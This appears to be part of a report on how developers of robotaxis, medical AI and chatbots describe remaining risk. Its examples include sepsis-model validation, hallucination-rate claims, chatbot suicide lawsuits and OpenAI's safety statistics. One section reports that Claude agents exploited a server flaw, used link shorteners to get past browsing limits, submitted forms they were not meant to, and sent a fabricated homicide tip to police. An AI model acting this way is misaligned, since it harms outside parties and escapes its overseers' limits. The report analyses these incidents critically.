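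Tesla is an exception to the pattern. It made the most exaggerated claims of the three and has lost both an administrative case and a jury trial over driver assistance, but it still sells cars in California and is expanding its robotaxi service. According to Axios, the insurer Lemonade halved its rates for Full Self-Driving after looking at Tesla's data.

A company's statements most clearly caused its legal trouble where the statements themselves were the offence. The DMV would have had no case against Tesla without the misleading names, and Cruise would not have paid its three penalties without the false and incomplete reports. In *Benavides*, the marketing was one part of the evidence, and how much it affected the outcome is unknown. Officials have investigated how Waymo's cars behave but have not, so far, penalized the company for anything it said.

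The cases are also a biased sample, because they would not include a company that overclaimed and never had a serious crash. A better test would compare two companies that had similar crashes but made different statements. Two crashes in January 2026 nearly allow this comparison, but the companies' statements were too similar. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a robotaxi run by Zoox, another operator, hit a car door that a driver was opening, possibly hurting the driver's hand. Zoox said that the door had opened "suddenly" and that contact was unavoidable, which is almost what Waymo said about the child.

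## Medical AI cases: sepsis alerts, clinical notes and diagnosis

When medical software makes a mistake, the patient may never learn that software was involved, whereas news of a robotaxi hitting someone usually comes out within days. An exaggerated claim about medical software can therefore persist until an outsider collects the data. In the examples below, one company advertised an error rate too low for ordinary checking to confirm, another published figures that its software did not match in a new hospital, and two more compared their software with doctors in simulated cases.

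### Pieces and the 1-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries and notes about hospital patients from their electronic records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Texas alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' safety.

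Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It signed an agreement with Texas in September 2024 and paid no penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) points out that the state's consumer law allows up to $10,000 per violation. For five years, Pieces must explain what its advertised metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers how to use its products and how those products could cause harm.

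The agreement doesn't establish the true rate. To support the claim by the rule of three, a company would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would rule out rates above 1 per 100,000 with 95% confidence. If it found one severe error, it would need to check about 474,000. At five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take 12 full-time reviewers about a year. If the reviewers missed half of the severe errors, they would have to check twice as many summaries.

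Pieces had enough summaries to choose from, having recently announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million. That figure includes summaries nobody checked. If the true rate were exactly 1 per 100,000, those summaries would contain about 54 severe hallucinations. A company could save labor by having a second program flag suspicious passages for people to review, but it would also have to measure how many severe errors that program missed.

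A much smaller review could have supported a more modest claim. After 3,000 checks with no severe errors, a company can say the severe error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A hospital could still plan around that figure, though it sounds far less impressive.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what "severe" means. Suppose a summary gives a patient's daily dose as 50 milligrams when it is 5, and a pharmacist catches the error before it causes harm. If only errors that hurt someone are severe, this one doesn't count, and the rate depends on the hospital's pharmacists as well as on the software. Including errors that could have hurt someone may make the rate for the same software many times higher. The rate also depends on the unit used. If a summary contains 50 factual statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 2,000 summaries.

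Pieces said that the industry had no system for classifying hallucinations by risk and that it was developing one. This was reasonable, but it let the company decide which of its own errors counted. The settlement's disclosure rule helps because a hospital can read the definition and reject it. It would be better still if outside clinicians set the definition before anyone started counting errors, and if two of them graded each error independently.

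Kelley Drye also quotes an advertisement in which the software drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". The phrase literally refers to drafting, but a tired doctor who sees it beside a claim of a near-zero error rate could easily take it as permission to skim. Her reading of the draft is one of the protections that keep the residual risk low.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

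Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%, so it missed 1,709 cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

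Epic replied that the researchers had used a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital. The first objection is weak, because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The second is stronger, because refitting a model to local patients can improve how it ranks them. But a hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" had little reason to suspect that the model might do so much worse without tuning.

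Much of the gap seems to come from timing. When the Michigan researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. The model was fairly good at recognizing sepsis already under way, but doctors need the warning earlier. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say the old model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate in the records even when its alert only reflects what the doctor already suspects.

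Models do worse in new hospitals partly because the patients differ, as with the hypothetical extubation system in London and Tokyo, and partly because the hospitals' practices differ. One emergency department may take blood from nearly everyone on arrival, while another tests only people who look ill. A missing blood result means different things in the two places, so a model trained in one will make mistakes in the other.

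In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that addressed the earlier criticisms of its method and could be refitted to each hospital's own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four hospital systems, all of which had refitted it.

| Hospital system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
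|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's claim was close to right, though it understated performance for two of the four systems. The new version scored higher than the old one in all four, where the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

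A hospital can learn little from even an accurate AUROC about how many false alarms its nurses will face. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a flagged patient in Oregon was more likely to have sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Alert thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

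The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases in advance. Excluding them is understandable, because there was almost no time to make a prediction, but a hospital told that the model "catches 60%" would not guess that they had been left out.

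Whether a study evaluates patients or individual scores can change the result even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new version in 31,951 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most studies do, and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. Both figures are correct, but the first shows how well the model picks out patients over a whole stay, while the second is closer to what a nurse needs to know when a particular alert appears.

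These results apply only to the new version. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations were using it as of August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original. A good AUROC also does not show that the alerts save lives, because these studies measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, not whether patients did better as a result.

### Babylon's comparison with doctors

In June 2018 the British company Babylon announced that its AI could diagnose patients as well as human doctors. The software had scored 81% on sample questions for the exam that new general practitioners must pass, compared with an average pass mark of 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, replied that sample questions don't necessarily represent the real exam, and that no app could do everything a general practitioner does.

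Babylon had stronger evidence than the exam. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors for the purpose of triage and diagnosis* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the software and seven doctors on written descriptions of invented patients. It rated 97% of the software's advice on where to seek care as safe, compared with an average of 93% for the doctors.

Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018), in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, objected that doctors had entered the symptoms in Babylon's study, although the product was for the public. They added that one poorly performing doctor had lowered the doctors' average, and that Babylon had not tested whether the differences could be due to chance. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the software was better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might be much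 worse.

If the software gave 3 unsafe answers in 100 cases, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That range includes the doctors' 7%, so the difference could be due to chance. The objection that doctors typed in the symptoms is more serious, because testing more cases the same way would not have answered it. A frightened patient may not know, as a doctor would, that pain spreading to the jaw is worth mentioning. Babylon used results from a test in which doctors entered the symptoms to promote an app that patients would use on their own. The app also carried a disclaimer, much like those in today's chatbots, that it gave information and not a diagnosis, and this contradicted the company's announcement.

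### Microsoft's 83%

Microsoft's test was much harder and closer to what doctors do. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version. The researchers gave the system, MAI-DxO, only two or three sentences about the patient in each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It then had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model had the full case file and revealed a finding only when MAI-DxO requested it. If MAI-DxO ordered a test that the file didn't mention, the second model generated a plausible result, because a missing result would have revealed that the test was irrelevant.

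In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, published in June 2025, King and Nori announced that Microsoft's diagnostic system was right in up to 85% of cases, more than four times as often as 21 experienced generalist physicians. But Microsoft had not let the physicians use search engines or other online sources. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticized the comparison for removing resources doctors normally rely on. Microsoft had a reason for the ban, since the answers to the journal cases were online, but the ban still made the doctors look worse than they would in a clinic.

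The version published in *Science* in October 2026 addressed that criticism. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians scored 22% without textbooks and online references and 36% with them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Its advantage is still very large, but it fell from more than fourfold in the 2025 announcement to 2.3-fold when physicians had references, and to 1.7-fold on the more typical cases.

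The study shows that, in simulated cases with a known answer, the system finds the diagnosis far more often than a generalist working alone, even one who can look things up. Other work has found similar results, including a Harvard study of emergency-room diagnoses with an older OpenAI model, which Angelo (2026) describes in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*. Citing Babylon to argue that such claims are mostly hype is now out of date.

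The study does not compare the system with specialists, who would normally take over cases this difficult. It also does not answer most of the questions about harm. Every patient in the 2025 version had a disease to find, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. Suppose 1,000 tired people visit a clinic and five are seriously ill. A system that found all five but also sent 100 healthy people for biopsies would get a perfect score on a test made up of those five. The emergency cases are more typical, but they are also simulated and do not include harms such as bleeding from a biopsy or a patient getting worse while waiting for a result.

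An accuracy score also treats all wrong answers alike. In the 2025 version, a language model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct. A 1 meant that following the diagnosis would probably lead to harmful care, while a 3 meant that the diagnosis identified the right kind of disease but made a major error. The share of 1s would come closer to measuring residual risk than accuracy does, and a doctor deciding whether to rely on the system would want to know it. If the system and the physicians had a similar share of 1s among their wrong answers, the system would be much safer, but nobody can infer that from their accuracy scores of 83% and 36%.

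Doctors also need to know what else an illness could be, so they can rule out the dangerous possibilities. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives. The study tested general-purpose models during 2025, so it may not apply to MAI-DxO, which keeps a ranked list of possible diseases and assigns one of its simulated doctors to argue against the leading diagnosis.

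Microsoft's test also shares part of Babylon's problem with the keyboard, because it supplied the patient's history in clinical language, which real patients rarely use. The company's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, should help because patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the patients independently. Some of these patients will presumably have nothing seriously wrong, so the researchers could also count false alarms. Measuring harm would require another study, in which doctors act on the system's advice and researchers track what happens to the patients.

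Nori and colleagues caution that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of the system. Microsoft nevertheless titled its October announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Most people will take that title as a claim about medicine as a whole, and many more will see it than will read the limitations.

### Why medical errors cause less of an outcry

No regulator responded to any of these claims as forcefully as California did to Cruise. Texas imposed no fine on Pieces, and no agency seems to have penalized Epic over the gap between its figures and Michigan's. Babylon collapsed in 2023, but for financial reasons.

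One explanation is that a single failure in medicine is hard to recognize. In the four hospital systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 7% and 12% of sepsis patients died in hospital. If the model failed to flag a patient who died, nobody can tell from that case alone whether an earlier alert would have saved her, and her doctors may have started treatment without one. A pattern of harm is hard to find even in large datasets. If a poor model raised the death rate among sepsis patients from 10% to 11%, researchers would need about 15,000 sepsis patients with the model and 15,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, far more than the 7,401 in the four systems combined.

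Harm from a faulty note should be easier to trace, since the false sentence stays in the record. But a doctor has usually signed the note, and in experiments by Awad and colleagues, people tended to blame the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes. The patient may not know that software wrote the draft. If a nurse corrects the error in time, it may leave no trace. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, must report their crashes to a federal agency, and bystanders often film them.

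Hospitals also have reasons to deal with problems quietly. Switching suppliers is expensive, which may help explain why so many organizations still had Epic's original model four years after the Michigan study. A hospital can have a financial stake in its supplier, too. About a week before the Texas settlement, Pieces announced a $25 million investment round in which two hospital groups, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, were prominent investors.

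Regulators may lack the powers they need. David Watkins, a British cancer doctor, spent years posting examples of bad advice from Babylon's chatbot. The company replied in 2020 that he had run about 2,400 tests and that its reviewers had found only 20 genuine errors. That is one error per 120 tests, but Watkins was looking for faults, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate for ordinary patients. TechCrunch reported in 2021 that Britain's medicines regulator had told Watkins it shared his concerns, and that the rules on such chatbots had gaps. At the time, a company could assess its own symptom checker and put it on the market as a low-risk device.

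The lack of a scandal is very weak evidence that a medical system is safe. But outsiders can check, because hospitals record what happens to every patient. In that respect, a sepsis model is easier to test than Tesla's software, whose data the company keeps to itself. Epic's model improved after outsiders published their results, without a lawsuit or a public campaign. However, Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients, and Epic's first version had been on the market for about three years when the Michigan study came out.

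## Chatbot cases: safeguards, crisis conversations and agents

A chatbot developer has the text of each conversation but seldom learns what the user did afterwards, so a chatbot's residual risk is harder to state than a sepsis model's.

Chatbots also present the usual difficulties of general-purpose models, since people use the same chatbot for homework and to discuss thoughts of suicide, and developers change the underlying model every few months. Some harms build up slowly. A chatbot may reinforce a user's delusion for several weeks without writing any message that a reviewer would call dangerous on its own. The developer has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or people, and each choice gives a different rate of harm.

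### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued the company that August, as Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

The same day, OpenAI published the statement *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

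This disclosure is more useful than a notice that "AI can make mistakes", because a parent could act on it, for instance by worrying more about a conversation that has gone on for weeks. But OpenAI did not say how long a conversation must be before the safeguards weaken, or how often they fail. It wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time", so it evidently knew before it told the public. The title is also a safety claim, and anyone who saw only the title would have been reassured.

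OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the lawsuit that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

The hundred referrals don't settle much, because they are what one would expect if the safeguards worked early on and failed later, as OpenAI itself had described. The terms-of-use argument also seems weak. Users in crisis are unlikely to read the terms, and OpenAI had built protections for such users, so it evidently foresaw them. The point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is harder to answer. The transcripts record what ChatGPT wrote, which is better evidence than investigators have about most missed sepsis alerts, but they can't show what he would have done without it.

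Lawyers filed seven more suits in California in November 2025. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits mostly concern how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and whether it took enough care, while Florida's suit more directly concerns what the company had said about safety.

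The complaints give one side's account, and their number does not measure harm. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 died at that rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect. A lawsuit can show how a safeguard failed in one case, but a court would need other evidence to learn how often that happens.

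### What the 0.15% measures

Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave only the percentage and called such conversations "extremely rare".

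The 1.2 million are people who showed signs of suicidal intent while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, how many it had helped, or how many went on to hurt themselves. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so some people would probably mention such thoughts to any product they talked to every day. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because many of the same people may appear in several weeks.

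The estimate also depends on software that flags conversations. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who had shown no sign of suicidal intent, it would add about 800,000 people to the estimate. Conversations that the software missed would lower the estimate. OpenAI warned that its figures might "change materially" as its methods improved.

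The choice of unit affects how rare the problem sounds here too. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did, a sevenfold difference.

In the terms used for cars and medical notes, the 0.15% is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. It indicates how many people each week are in a state where a bad answer could matter a great deal. To estimate the residual risk, an outsider would also need to know how often ChatGPT answers these people badly.

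### "65% to 80%" fewer bad answers

OpenAI came close to publishing that rate when it announced that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. But it did not say how common those responses were before the update. A 65% reduction would leave 35,000 bad answers per million if 10% of answers in these conversations had previously fallen short, but 3,500 if 1% had.

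OpenAI supported the claim with three kinds of evidence.

| Type of conversation | Reduction in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Reduction according to clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | Answers that fell short on a hard test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 73% to 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 3% |

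OpenAI reports absolute error rates only for its hard test, which uses conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. As the company rightly says, those rates don't represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it reports only the proportion by which the model has improved, so readers can't tell how often the model fails in a typical conversation about suicide.

A proportional reduction can be more reliable than the absolute rates, which is a good reason to report it. If the software that grades answers misses half of the bad ones in both versions, both absolute rates will be half their true values, but the proportional reduction will still be correct. Waymo's ratio is likewise more reliable than its absolute crash rates. But Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, whose risk people know something about, while OpenAI compared its model with an earlier version whose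 failure rate it had never published. OpenAI could have given a rough range for that rate and explained its doubts.

OpenAI left the same gap in August, when it said that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In October, it reported that the previous GPT-5, apparently the same model, had fallen short on 73% of the hard test for such conversations. Both figures can be correct, but few people who read the August claim would have expected the October result.

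The clinicians' results are the most independent of the three, although OpenAI recruited them. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found smaller reductions than the automated measurements had. This is a little surprising because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than August's GPT-5. They may have reviewed different conversations or applied stricter standards. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, while two people guessing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time.

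None of these percentages separates serious failures from minor ones. An answer counts as a failure if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, whether it omitted a hotline number or encouraged someone to die. A 65% reduction in failures might therefore come largely from adding hotline numbers. OpenAI would show the remaining danger better if it reported the most serious failures separately.

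OpenAI also said its latest models had "over 95% reliability" in long, difficult conversations, without defining reliability. If this means that 95% of conversations contain no failure, one in 20 goes wrong. If it means that 95% of individual answers are acceptable, a conversation with 20 answers has a 64% chance of including at least one bad one, assuming failures are independent. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further changes to help ChatGPT detect danger that emerges gradually.

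### Bots that claim to be therapists

A companion chatbot can make an overclaim that nobody at the company wrote. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of which other users created. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had presented themselves to him as a real person and a licensed psychotherapist.

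Character.AI replied to such criticism by pointing to its warnings. Its chats carried a reminder that everything the characters say is made up, and it later added stronger notices to characters with names like "therapist" or "doctor". Such a reminder is probably enough for a pirate character. It works less well for a character whose whole appeal is its advice, because users can't both heed the warning and rely on the advice.

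A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths or whether the warnings were adequate.

In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI and Meta for allegedly misleadingly marketing chatbots as mental health tools. Character.AI replied that its characters were fictional and meant for entertainment. Meta said it clearly labeled its AIs and that they directed people to qualified professionals when appropriate. Both replies concern what the companies told users, but the investigation also raises the question of what the chatbots told users, which a company can't answer by quoting its own labels.

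Character.AI made a more substantial change in November 2025, when it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In the terms of the medical-device standard, it narrowed the product's intended use. How much this protects children depends on how well the company can identify users under 18. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children.

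Chatbots can help some people with their mental health. In a randomized Dartmouth trial with 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger. The result supports a claim about Therabot under that kind of supervision, but not about a general-purpose companion that someone has named "Psychologist".

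### A false tip and twenty visa applications

AI agents, which browse websites and fill in forms for their users, can affect people who have never used them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes several such cases involving Claude models. During tests and internal work, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

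In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

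Claude sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The site's filter marked the tip as spam and no detective received it, but the police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Landymore gives 8 October as the date Anthropic told the police, while CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives 7 October. By the earlier date, the delay was 81 days, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72. Faster reporting would have helped only a little, because the larger failure was in monitoring.

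"Minimal" reasonably describes the effect on the investigation but understates the risk, because the police's spam filter, not Anthropic's safeguards, prevented the harm. The police said that their procedures had limited the impact but did not make the fabrication less serious. If the filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a grieving family might have heard that there was a new lead. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police reminding technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

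The impact also varied among those affected. Anthropic had to correct its tests. The police had to search their records for a tip they had never asked for, and the owners of the affected servers and databases had to find out what Claude had done there. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the State Department had to deal with 20 visa applications, 19 from August and one from May. The department processed none of them, and an official said that no agency systems had been compromised.

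Officials have described 21 forms, and nobody acted on any of them. Even if the forms had been independent trials, that record would be compatible with up to a 13% chance that an agency acts on the next one. The evidence is weaker than that because the forms were far from independent, with 20 of them going to a single department.

Anthropic limited its claim to the cases it had identified "to date" and said its review was continuing, but it left out most of what a reader would need to judge how common the behavior was. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company didn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of test runs. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but these reasons don't justify leaving out the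 totals as well.

A calibrated version could have been almost as short: "Claude models submitted at least 21 forms to public agencies that they should not have submitted. No agency acted on them, in one case because a spam filter caught the form. We took 72 days to notice that one. We are still searching our records, so we expect the count to rise and cannot yet say how often this happens." This version would give a police department a reason to check its spam filters, which the phrase "minimal real-world impact" does not.

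Anthropic had given fuller numbers a month earlier for more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth turned up in transcripts that search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as severe. Readers could see how extensively the company had searched and that its first count had been too low. The conclusion still held after October because Anthropic had limited it to incidents of similar or worse severity.

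A company that searches harder for incidents will usually report more of them. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in September, but readers can't tell from such counts whose models behave better without knowing how each company searched.

Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch this behavior. This was a stronger response than Waymo's around school buses because it removed the exposure while the company worked on a remedy, but it did not cover agents that customers run. According to Rijo, Anthropic also said that its new tools blocked every case it had described. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company already knew about those cases when it tested the tools. The tools' performance on new cases would be more informative.

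The disclosure also affected other developers. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the administration would now require AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents, though the statement named no penalties. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police would probably never have known where the tip came from. Enforcing the requirement would reduce the disadvantage that companies face when they disclose incidents others could hide.

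### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC began examining AI developers before Anthropic published its October report. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children, as part of a study rather than a prosecution. In mid-October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

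Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

A subpoena only demands information, so none of this shows that either company deceived anyone. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit the FTC's test for deception well, because the police were not Anthropic's customers. The agency might have a better case if it found that a company had promised customers its agents would respect limits while knowing they often didn't. For OpenAI, it could ask whether the claim of "65% to 80%" fewer bad answers misled users about how many remained.

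In its investigation, the FTC can at least demand the failure rates that OpenAI left out and the totals that Anthropic did not give. But it generally has to keep the documents it obtains confidential, so users might not see those figures unless the agency brings a case.

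## What developers now publish about remaining risk

Unless a regulator or a court steps in, outsiders learn about an AI system's residual risk mostly from documents its developer writes. A system card, published with a new model, describes the model's abilities, tests and known risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, is broader, assessing the company's safeguards as well as its models, including those that only staff use. Hospitals and employers get instructions for use, which EU law will require for high-risk systems. Most chatbot users see only the line under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes.

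The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's report has 186 pages, and few hospital managers will read it before they buy a chatbot. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, proposed a shorter standard document for buyers and regulators. It would list nine kinds of risk and show which ones apply to a system and whether the developer has done anything about each. In their sample summary for a coding assistant, a green check mark means the developer has taken some responsibility for addressing a risk. They stress that reducing a risk doesn't eliminate it, but a hurried buyer could easily take the check mark to mean the problem is solved.

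### What reviewers find when they read many documents

Researchers learn what an industry doesn't disclose by answering the same list of questions about each company or document, a method they call coding. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) does this for developers of general-purpose models and scores them out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive.

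Developers tend to publish test results for their models' abilities and risks. They say less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part, whether anyone could repeat the work, and whether the test questions also appeared in the training data. A model that has already seen the answers may score well without having the ability being tested. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle for transparency. The researchers who ranked them suspect that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent.

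The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company that openly reported an alarming failure rate would deserve a good score. A published result can still be uninformative. For example, OpenAI reported "65% to 80%" fewer bad answers without saying how many remained.

Reviews of medical devices have found similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorized in 2024. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that a device classifies correctly. A hospital needs both to judge how often a device will miss disease and how often it will raise a false alarm. Only 15.5% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 16.7% reported a pre-agreed plan for how the manufacturer may change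 the software.

The agency may have seen data that the public summary omits, so a missing figure doesn't mean that nobody measured it. These reviews show only what a hospital can find out, which may be less than the manufacturer knows.

The coding also loses information. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, three investigators wrote a codebook and six team members used it to extract data from the summaries, settling disagreements by discussion. They recorded, for example, whether a summary mentioned specificity and whether it reported a patient outcome such as survival. A "yes" doesn't show whether the figure came from 50 patients or 50,000. The team also looked up adverse events and recalls, which a review of the summaries alone would have missed.

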